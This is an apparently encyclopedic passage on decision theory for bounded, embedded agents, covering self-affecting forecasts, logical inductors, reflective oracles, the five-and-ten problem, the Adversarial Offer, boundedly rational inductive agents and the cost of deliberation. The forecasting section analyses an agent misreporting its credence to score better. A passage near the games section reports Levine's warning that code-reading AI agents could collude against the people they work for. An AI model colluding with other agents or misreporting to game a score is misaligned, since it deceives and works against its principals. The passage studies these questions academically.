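The agent can make the event easier to predict by lowering its report, which pushes the chance further from 0.5. It gains twice as much from this as it loses by misreporting. An agent that judged its credences by their effects would therefore not regard 0.375 as its most accurate credence, even though 0.375 would be exactly right if the agent adopted it.

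The misreport here is small, but others can matter more. For squared error with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report differs from the resulting chance by at most the forecast's influence (0.2 in this example) times the report's distance from 0.5. Reports near 0 and 1 can therefore be the furthest off. If the chance is 0.1 + 0.2p, the self-confirming report is 0.125, but the best-scoring report is 0, so an agent that follows the score will report that the event can't happen when it has a 10 per cent chance.

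Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited circumstances. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper rule, there are events for which the only self-confirming report doesn't get the best score, even when the forecast has limited influence. With two outcomes and a known limit on that influence, some rules keep the misreport as small as we like. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, and might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 but a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small for every event with a given limit on the forecast's influence.

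Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, where the chances depended linearly on the report in a randomly chosen way. Over 948 runs scored by squared error, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting chances and 0.15 away from the self-confirming report. These are toy examples, and they don't show how much influence real forecasters have.

A forecaster who must give a self-confirming report may still have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues model a bank run in which forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run are all self-confirming. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so squared error gives no reason to prefer the forecast that reassures customers to the one that makes a run 90 per cent likely.

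One solution is for the agent to ignore its own influence on the chance. It reports the current chance as if it were fixed, observes the new chance that its report produces, and repeats. In the example with chance 0.3 + 0.2p, an agent that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4, 0.38 and 0.376, and approaches 0.375. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for several learning methods. They also show that the equilibrium price in a prediction market is close to a self-confirming report if each trader has little weight. In their bank example, however, the result depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts at 50 per cent moves down to 10 per cent, and one that starts at 70 per cent moves up to 90 per cent.

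### Prices that settle on the threshold

None of these methods helps with S, because S has no self-confirming report. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-confirming report if the chance of an event changes continuously with the report, but the chance of S is 1 for every credence below 0.5 and drops to 0 at 0.5.

Logical inductors, whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit in the long run, deal with this by limiting how sharply traders can react to prices. Suppose the agent prices a new sentence each day, and the nth sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.5 as n grows, and that the same holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

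To see why, suppose a trader buys 0.5 − p tickets when the price is p. At a price of 0.4, the sentence is true, so the trader gains 0.06 by buying a tenth of a ticket. At 0.6, the sentence is false, and the trader gains the same amount by selling a tenth of a ticket. The trader's total gains would grow without limit if the price kept differing from 0.5 by a fixed amount, but its order shrinks to zero as the price approaches 0.5.

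Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, the scanner will measure your confidence in this very claim as below 80 per cent. If you are nearly certain that it will, you have reason to doubt it, and if you are doubtful, you have reason to be confident. Your confidence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side of 80 per cent the scanner will show.

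The inductor therefore cannot know its own prices exactly. It can learn that today's price is very close to 0.5, but it cannot reliably tell which side of 0.5 the price is on. The bookie who exploited Alice can also exploit the inductor, because it is protected only against traders whose orders change continuously with the price, and his orders jump at 0.5. He can read the exact price, buy the ticket if the price is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, and gain about 0.50 every day.

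The inductor's prices also have a larger squared error in Caie's comparison than an incoherent pair would. In the long run, the prices of the nth sentence and its negation on day n must sum to almost exactly 1, so both approach 0.5, with a combined squared error of about 0.5. The theorem describes only an endless series of sentences, so it doesn't apply to an agent like Alice that faces one such claim once.

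### Random answers

An agent can also protect itself by being unpredictable. Suppose Alice's credence depends on a coin toss and is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.50. A bookie who sees her price before betting still takes at least 0.50 from her. But a bookie who has to choose between buying and selling before he sees the price can't be sure of winning. If he buys, he gains 0.51 half the time and loses 0.50 the other half, for an average gain of 0.005. If he sells, he loses 0.005 on average.

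Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used randomness in a similar way in 2015, when they introduced reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. The program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above the threshold. It has to answer no if the probability is below the threshold and the program always halts with 0 or 1. If the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

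We can rewrite Alice's problem as a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0, a contradiction. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1, also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, so the oracle answers yes half the time. If the threshold were 0.4, the oracle would have to answer yes 60 per cent of the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle can meet all these requirements at once.

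The probability of 0.5 is now exactly right, which no fixed credence in S can be. But this works because the oracle's random answer makes the program's output a chance event, no longer determined by a credence. The answer also has to stay hidden until the bets are placed, because a bookie who sees it first knows what the program will output and can win every time.

No algorithm can replace a reflective oracle. If an algorithm could calculate even roughly how often the oracle answers yes to each question, it could always tell programs that output 1 from programs that output 0. That is impossible, by the same argument that shows coherent prices for arithmetic can't be computed.

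The definition also leaves some answers open. For example, a program might output 1 if the oracle answers that the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The oracle's answer then makes itself correct, like Bob's credence at the chasm. Probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 all satisfy the definition, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should expect.

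## When the payoff depends on the agent's choice

Alice could not find a stable credence because her credence determined whether she got the promotion. An agent has the same difficulty finding a stable choice when an option's value depends on which option it picks. Alice could still protect her money by setting a price that differed from her credence, but an agent that has to pick an option has no similar protection.

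*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An artificial agent has two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise.

| The program chooses | First option is worth | Second option is worth | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
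| First | 1/2 | 1 | Second |
| Second | 1/2 | 0 | First |

Suppose the agent is deterministic, logically omniscient, and always takes the option worth more. Its choice follows from its code, so it knows in advance which option it will choose, and it also knows what both are worth. Whichever option it is going to choose, the other is worth more, so it chooses the other. This is a contradiction, so no such agent exists.

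But the problem looks easy from outside. A program that takes the first option gets 1/2, and a program that takes the second gets 0. No deterministic program gets the 1 in the top row, because the second option is worth 1 only if the program doesn't take it. The contradiction comes from requiring the agent to compare what it gets with what it would have got from the other option.

### The five-and-ten problem

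What an agent would have got by choosing differently is hard to define even when nothing in the environment works against it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 would leave it with more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

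Let P be the claim "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". No proof of P should exist, but given enough time the agent always finds one.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well, because in formal logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
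4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's proof system can verify this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true can also prove the claim. So P has a proof, and the agent takes $5.

Each step is valid and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating P as information about what would happen if it took $10. More thinking doesn't help, because there is no false belief to correct. The problem also doesn't depend on logical omniscience, since this agent has limited time to search for proofs.

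The agent's rule treats the two actions differently, because taking the $10 is only its default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for both actions. It takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. However, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an early formal version of the problem, shows that this result is fragile. Suppose the world's program runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The correct proof must then include the steps of the calculation, which makes it longer. The misleading proof relies only on the agent not taking the $10, so it doesn't get longer, and the agent may find it first. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing, the misleading proof might even lead the agent to the right choice.

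An agent that is uncertain about its own action can still reason badly about the alternatives. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would also do many harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to be disastrous and keeps going left, although the right path itself may be good.

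One remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, so that it learns what each action leads to. But an action can have different consequences when nobody expects it. For example, a security guard might profit from a single theft that no interviewer could have foreseen, but an applicant who was disposed to steal would not get the job. An agent that learned about theft only from rare experiments would wrongly conclude that being disposed to steal is profitable.

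In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) finds both faults in agents that choose using a logical inductor. The agent compares its expected payoff if it takes $5 with its expected payoff if it takes $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking $10 would pay badly. The agent then takes $5, so the market refunds every bet that was conditional on its taking $10. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bets in the next round. Other traders can't profit by betting against it, because the market would refund their bets too.

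If this agent occasionally chooses at random, it learns to take the $10 almost always. Garrabrant then adds a much larger reward that the agent receives if a predictor with the same information expects it to take $5. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so in those rounds taking $10 pays more whatever the predictor expected. The agent learns to take $10 and misses the larger reward.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

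Philosophers have two main theories of how to value an action in such cases. Under causal decision theory, an agent values an action by what it would cause, while under evidential decision theory, the agent values it by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because nothing he does now can change their contents. An evidential decision theorist takes only the second, because agents who do so nearly always find the million. Causal decision theorists therefore tend to get less money, but they can reply that the second box was already empty when they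 chose.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case where this reply is unavailable because the agent could leave without losing anything. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them think her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right.

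A box that the buyer chooses contains $3 with probability 0.25, so on average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar. But a causal decision theorist instead uses his credences about the prediction before taking his own choice into account, because his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three credences sum to 1, these two probabilities sum to 1 + p₀. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys.

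| Who is valuing the purchase | Chance that the bought box contains $3 | Buyer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal decision theorist before choosing | At least 0.50 | At least +$0.50 |
| Seller | 0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Causal decision theorist after paying | 0.25 | −$0.25 |

The buyer makes a profit of $2 a quarter of the time, so this isn't a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer create a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and on Monday he values that purchase as an outsider would, at −$0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, though he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

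The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer. A third party could make the prediction, fill and close the boxes, and give them to the seller.

### Whether the loss shows irrationality

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, and consider several ways its supporters might respond.

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody can predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and the seller makes an average profit of about 5 cents. People are often this predictable. By 2020, a rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million online rounds against people. A deterministic computer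 program is completely predictable if the seller can run its code, so many embedded agents can't use this defence.

A buyer could choose by tossing a coin, which would stop the seller from predicting which box he will buy. But under orthodox causal decision theory he never strictly prefers to do this, and the seller can discourage it by emptying both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin then causes him to lose money, so he goes back to choosing without it.

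A supporter could also accept the loss. For the single offer, he can say that an expected loss depends on how one calculates expectations, which is what the two theories disagree about. That reply doesn't work for the Monday offer, where the $0.20 loss is certain. But the Monday offer involves two decisions, and Hedden rejects all Dutch books that spread over time, because an agent can only decide what to do now. Schwarz discusses the Monday offer in *More troublesome sequential choices*, along with another sequence of choices that J. Dmitri Gallow used against causal decision theory in 2021.

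Changing one's mind over time is not always a fault. A causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem would pay, before the predictor examines him, to commit himself to taking one box, because the commitment could still affect what the predictor does. After the examination, he would take both. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay to commit herself to one box before looking, but would take both once she had seen what was inside.

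Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in both of these cases an event explains the change. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction. The buyer has the same aims and the same evidence about the boxes on both days, whereas Hedden's Russian wanted different things at different ages. The buyer just stops treating Tuesday's choice as something to predict once he has to make it, which makes his loss much harder to excuse than the Russian's.

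Changes to causal decision theory help only partly. One version allows only options that still look best once the agent knows it will choose them. No option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test, because knowing that he will buy one box makes the other look better to the buyer, and knowing that he will buy neither makes both look good. Another version has the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay the $0.20, but he still buys a box when there is only one offer. A third version lets him keep several sets of credences and judge each option by whichever set makes it look worst. He then declines to buy, since each box is probably empty according to one of the sets, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

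### A criterion based only on rewards received

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems, each with finitely many options. In every round, the agent picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Their theory defines no reward for the options the agent doesn't pick, so they avoid asking what reward another option would have given.

In each round, the agent also estimates its reward. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent, with a recommended option and a promised reward for each round. For example, one hypothesis might always recommend the first option and promise 1/2. The criterion is relative to a chosen class of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within a certain time.

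A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must meet two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ its reward, then for any positive margin, however small, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must eventually stay below that margin as T grows. The agent may overestimate in some rounds if it makes up for this in others, and this condition does not limit underestimation.

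The second condition is that the agent covers every hypothesis in the class. Three definitions are needed to state it:

- The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates.
- A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option that the hypothesis recommended.
- The hypothesis's empirical record up to round T is the sum of reward minus promise over the rounds in the test set so far.

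An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if there is a test set on which the record, checked at each rejection, falls towards minus infinity. Suppose a hypothesis always promises 0.8 and its tests yield 0.5 on average. Its record falls by about 0.3 per test and reaches about −30 after a hundred tests. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if it never stops testing it, though the tests can become rarer over time.

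The two conditions work against each other. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, but then every hypothesis with a positive promise would outpromise it, including those that keep their promises. If it always estimated 1, no hypothesis could outpromise it, but it would have to earn 1 on average to avoid overestimating.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the criterion needs promises by considering the simpler rule of following whichever policy has earned more on average in tests. Suppose an agent can choose between rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. It tests the policy "take the larger number" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller number" only in even rounds. The first policy averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. The criterion avoids this bias by comparing what each hypothesis earns in a test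 with what it promised for that round. A hypothesis that recommends the larger number and promises exactly that amount has a record of 0 whichever rounds the agent tests it in, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance from the agent over time. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

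| Hypothesis | Promise | Balance | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Here B wins and the agent estimates 0.6. A promised more but has too little money to back its promise. If the reward is 0.5, B's balance falls to 1.3 before its next allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, but the average amount given out per round to all hypotheses combined must approach zero. For example, hypothesis i can receive an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in every round n after round i.

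This limits how much the agent can overestimate its reward on average. When its estimate exceeds its reward, the winning hypothesis loses the difference. Since no hypothesis can bid more than it has, the hypotheses' total losses, minus their gains, can't exceed the allowances paid out so far. With the rule above, those allowances total at most about 12.3 over the first thousand rounds, or 0.012 per round, and this per-round limit keeps falling.

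The auction also covers every hypothesis. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have been unable to afford a bid equal to its promise, so its balance is below 1. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, its total allowance grows without limit, yet its balance is below 1 in each of those rounds. It can only have lost the rest by winning auctions and earning less than it bid. Those auctions are its tests, so its record on them falls without limit.

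The allowance rule determines how long this takes. From its allowance alone, the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10⁴⁴ rounds to accumulate a balance of 1. If the allowance shrank with the square root of the round number instead, it would need fewer than 3,000 rounds. But bad hypotheses might then cause more overestimation, because the limit on average overestimation after a thousand rounds would be about 0.10 instead of 0.012.

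Computing the auction takes only slightly longer than computing the hypotheses. If every hypothesis can produce its recommendation and promise for round t in time proportional to some function g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows without limit but can grow as slowly as we like. The factor grows because the agent runs more and more hypotheses. Unlike the algorithm for logical induction, the agent never has to search for a consistent set of prices.

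The agent needs the extra factor. If it ran within the same time limit as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but would never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option. Every BRIA must therefore have slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers, except in trivial cases where it nearly always has only one option or estimates 1.

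### Digits of pi, adversarial offers and ten dollars

Suppose one option pays 0.6 and the other pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1, and 0 otherwise. As Savage observed of a similar bet, the standard theory requires the agent to calculate the digit. But taking the 0.6 seems right if the agent can't predict the digit better than chance.

In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, the agent faces such a choice in every round t. It can take the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi or a known amount xₜ. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises xₜ always has a record of 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least xₜ in all but finitely many rounds. A second hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't tell in advance which digits are 1s, the average reward in the tests is 0.5, and the record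 rises by about 0.01 per test. So the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, and the same holds for those that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

So in the long run, the agent must estimate at least the larger of xₜ and about 0.5. Since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, it must earn an average of 0.55. Without predicting the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when xₜ is 0.3 and the known amount when xₜ is 0.6, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

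The Simplified Adversarial Offer is easier. The first option always pays 1/2, so a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 1/2 is always correct, and the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent can therefore earn what it estimates only if the share of rounds in which it takes the first option approaches 100 per cent. The agent doesn't need to work out what the second option would have paid.

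The criterion also deals with the five-and-ten problem. If we count $10 as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, an agent that kept taking the $5 could not estimate more than 0.5 without overestimating its reward. A hypothesis that recommended the $10 and promised 1 would outpromise the agent in every round, so the agent would have to test it, even if it had a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. Each test would yield a reward of exactly 1, so the agent would have no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

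### Guaranteed and random payoffs

The examples with known amounts are cases of a general theorem. Suppose an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option and an amount it is certain to pay if the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all efficiently computable hypotheses earns at least the average of those amounts in the long run. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends these options and promises these amounts. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, because the options always pay what it promises.

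An agent that can always decline to bet, for a payoff of zero, is protected against Dutch books because it will lose nothing on average in the long run. It also learns to refuse the boxes in the Adversarial Offer if the seller repeats the offer and stays 75 per cent accurate, because buying costs it $0.25 on average and declining costs nothing.

The theorem limits only the average loss. If an agent lost $0.20 to a bookie in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its average loss per round would still approach zero, but its total losses would grow without limit. A logical inductor is better protected, because each efficiently computable trader with limited risk can take only a limited total from it.

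A similar theorem covers options with random payoffs. If the payoffs are independent and an efficient program can calculate their expected values, then with probability 1 the agent earns at least those expected values on average. The result also holds for pseudorandom payoffs, such as remote digits of pi if they are as unpredictable as they look. The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent as well as to the hypotheses. If the agent could tell which digits were 0s, it could test a hypothesis only on those digits, which would make the hypothesis's record misleadingly bad.

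### Agents that play against each other

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the other chooses, and each tries to predict the other. Suppose two BRIAs repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.3 |

Defecting guarantees an agent at least 0.3, so by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs each BRIA averages at least 0.3 in the long run. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a pattern of play gives each player more than the highest payoff it can guarantee itself with a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. This includes patterns in which the players coordinate their moves. Mutual cooperation meets the condition because it gives each player 0.7, which is more than 0.3.

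For example, the proof constructs two agents that always estimate their payoff at 0.5. In 90 per cent of rounds, both cooperate and neither tests anything. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then gets only 0.3 in every test, so the agent is entitled to reject it. Defecting in a cooperative round would have yielded 1, but the agent never defects in those rounds. The hypotheses can't exploit this because they can't predict which rounds are for testing.

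In the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, players cooperate now to avoid punishment later, but BRIAs aim only at the reward for the current round. Many other learning methods, including those that minimise regret, converge to defection in this game. But the theorem shows only that cooperative pairs exist. The two agents in the proof coordinate when to test and when to punish, and other pairs of BRIAs will defect.

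Real programs might coordinate by reading each other's code. Levine describes this kind of play as nearly unexplored and warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. He also discusses a proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which those people change their agents' available actions and incentives so that none of the people ends up worse off, however the agents play.

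### Regret about options nobody took

Most theories of learning by trial and error do assign values to untaken options. They define regret as the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best available strategy, and they require average regret per round to approach zero. A deterministic agent can't meet this requirement in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, because whichever option it takes, the other would have paid 1/2 more.

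An agent can meet a low-regret requirement by randomising in a way the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to the requirement because some agents may have no such source of randomness, and because minimising regret can reduce the agent's actual reward. They illustrate the second point with a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first.

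| Probability of the first option | Expected reward | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always takes the second option and gets the lowest payoff. Its regret is zero because both options yield 0.25 when it never takes the first.

Because BRIAs count only actual rewards, they generally act as evidential decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, they learn to take one box, provided the predictor can foresee their tests. In Garrabrant's version, the predictor knows no more than the agent and can't foresee when the agent will experiment. Taking the $5 as an experiment then doesn't earn the larger reward, so no hypothesis can safely promise that reward, and the theorem on guaranteed payoffs doesn't apply.

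### One round at a time

An agent that aims only at its current reward can lose reward in other situations when its behaviour now affects how others treat it later. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which a player draws a high or a low card and may show it to her opponent. He then states a probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. He does best by being accurate, and he is good at working out how she plays.

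If she never shows her card, he says 0.5 and she loses $0.25 every time. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but he knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and $0.50 on average. Before the draw, she would want to commit to never showing her card, but once she holds a low card, showing it saves her $0.25.

A BRIA can't settle on never showing its card. If it did, its reward, counted as 1 minus the loss, would be 0.75 in every round. A hypothesis that recommends showing low cards and promises 1 always delivers that reward, so the agent would have to estimate 1 in nearly all low-card rounds. To avoid overestimating overall, it would then have to estimate 0.5 or less on average in high-card rounds. But a hypothesis that recommends hiding high cards and promises 0.75 also always delivers, and it would promise more than the agent's estimate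 again and again.

Updateless decision theory solves the card game by having the agent follow the plan that would have looked best before it saw its card. This requires an earlier point of view from which the agent had already considered every possibility. Garrabrant notes that nobody knows how to combine the theory with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no fixed starting credences to return to.

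### Decisions that come only once

All the guarantees for BRIAs concern infinite sequences of decisions. A BRIA would still be a BRIA if we changed its choices and estimates in the first million rounds without affecting later problems and rewards. An agent that has to choose once between 0.6 and a remote digit of pi can therefore take the digit, estimate its reward at 1, and still satisfy the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us how best to use a given amount of computation on an arbitrary problem. Bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a particular machine can run, applies to finite tasks, but the designer still has to find that program, which is hard.

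Learning by testing also assumes that the agent survives its tests. The BRIA criterion doesn't let an agent reject a hypothesis by argument alone. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a payoff of 1 for pressing a certain button, a BRIA with a lower estimate must keep pressing the button to justify rejecting the hypothesis. This is reasonable if pressing the button sometimes wastes a round, but not if it destroys the agent.

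Finally, each reward has to arrive in its own round, which restricts what an agent can bet on. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable (2024)* points out that such decision problems can depend only on logical questions that a bounded calculation answers by the time of payment. An agent could bet on a digit of pi, for example, but not on the twin prime conjecture, because no finite search through the numbers could show whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

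## When thinking has a price

A bettor pricing a ticket on one digit of the product of two binary numbers could multiply the numbers first. If multiplying took no time or other resources, the bettor would have no reason not to, because I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected value never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses.

### Why free information can't hurt

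Suppose an agent can take 0.6 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if a remote digit of pi is odd. Its credence that the digit is odd is 0.5, so it takes the 0.6. If it could compute the digit first at no cost, it would take the ticket when the digit was odd and the 0.6 otherwise. That plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the calculation is worth 0.2 to the agent.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short general proof. Let P(e) be the probability of result e, and V(a, e) the expected value of option a once the agent knows e. Then

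maxₐ Σₑ P(e)V(a, e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ V(a, e).

The left side is the value of choosing now, when the agent has to pick the same option whatever the result. The right side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, when it can pick a different option for each one. It can still pick the same one every time, so it can't do worse. Ramsey sketched a version of this argument before Good, in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

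The proof assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the options are worth. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update correctly and then choose the best option. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look into the closed box, because she expects to take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

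Hacking used Good's theorem to explain why anybody should do logic at all. His weakened axioms alone give nobody a reason to draw a new inference. The theorem does, because an inference with an uncertain result works like an experiment. A logically omniscient agent is never uncertain about the result, so calculating has no value for it.

Thinking often produces results that nobody could have listed beforehand. Skyrms extends the theorem to such cases for agents that trust their later credences as van Fraassen's version of Reflection requires. In the example, the best option is worth 0.6 at any credence up to 0.6, and above that its value equals the credence. Because the graph of this value never curves downwards, the average value of the best option can't fall if thinking could move a credence of 0.5 to higher or lower ones that average 0.5.

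### The price of an inference

Inferences take time, if nothing else. In Hacking's example, a choice depends on which of two binary products is larger. Guessing is worth $0.80 to the agent, calculating is worth $2.40 before costs, and each inference costs $0.25.

| Inferences needed | Cost | Value of calculating, after costs | Value of guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $0.50 | $1.90 | $0.80 |
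| 6 | $1.50 | $0.90 | $0.80 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $0.65 | $0.80 |

Calculating is worthwhile if it takes up to six inferences, but not if it takes seven. By the same reasoning, Savage's bettor can leave the digit of pi uncomputed without making a mistake.

This fits what Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, which holds that learning has a hidden downside in apparent exceptions to the rule about free information, and that the agent faces an ordinary trade-off once we state that downside. But the trade-off is ordinary only if the agent already knows the numbers in the table.

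### Deciding how long to think

Suppose the agent thinks the calculation is equally likely to take two inferences or ten. Ten would cost $2.50, more than the calculation is worth. The agent could first check how many it takes, and calculate only if it takes two.

| Plan | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Guess | $0.80 |
| Calculate without checking | $0.90 |
| Check with one inference, then decide | $1.10 |
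| Check with two inferences, then decide | $0.85 |

So checking pays if it takes one inference, but not if it takes two. But the agent has to work out this table to know that. If working it out takes three inferences, the agent has spent $0.75 and can expect at most $0.35 in total, so it should have guessed at the start. It could have learned that only by calculating even more. Savage suspected that this regress might lead to paradox.

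Hacking replied that we can ignore the cost of the last level of deliberation when it is small. That is reasonable for a company that spends an afternoon deciding whether to commission a year of engineering calculations. His reply doesn't help the agent in the table, because the best plan improves on guessing by only $0.30 and a single inference costs $0.25. Almost any deliberation about the problem costs more than it could save.

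The same difficulty can arise when the stakes are high. In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility from "type II" rationality, which also accounts for the time and effort that deliberation takes. One of his applications was a chess program that chooses which continuations to examine. Choosing them perfectly would require working out which ones will reveal the best move before time runs out, which can be harder than choosing a move.

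Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*), studied agents that stop deliberating once they find an option above a preset "aspiration level". Such an agent doesn't have to estimate what it would gain by thinking longer. But somebody has to set the level, and a bad choice makes the agent stop too early or too late.

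### From the best action to the best program

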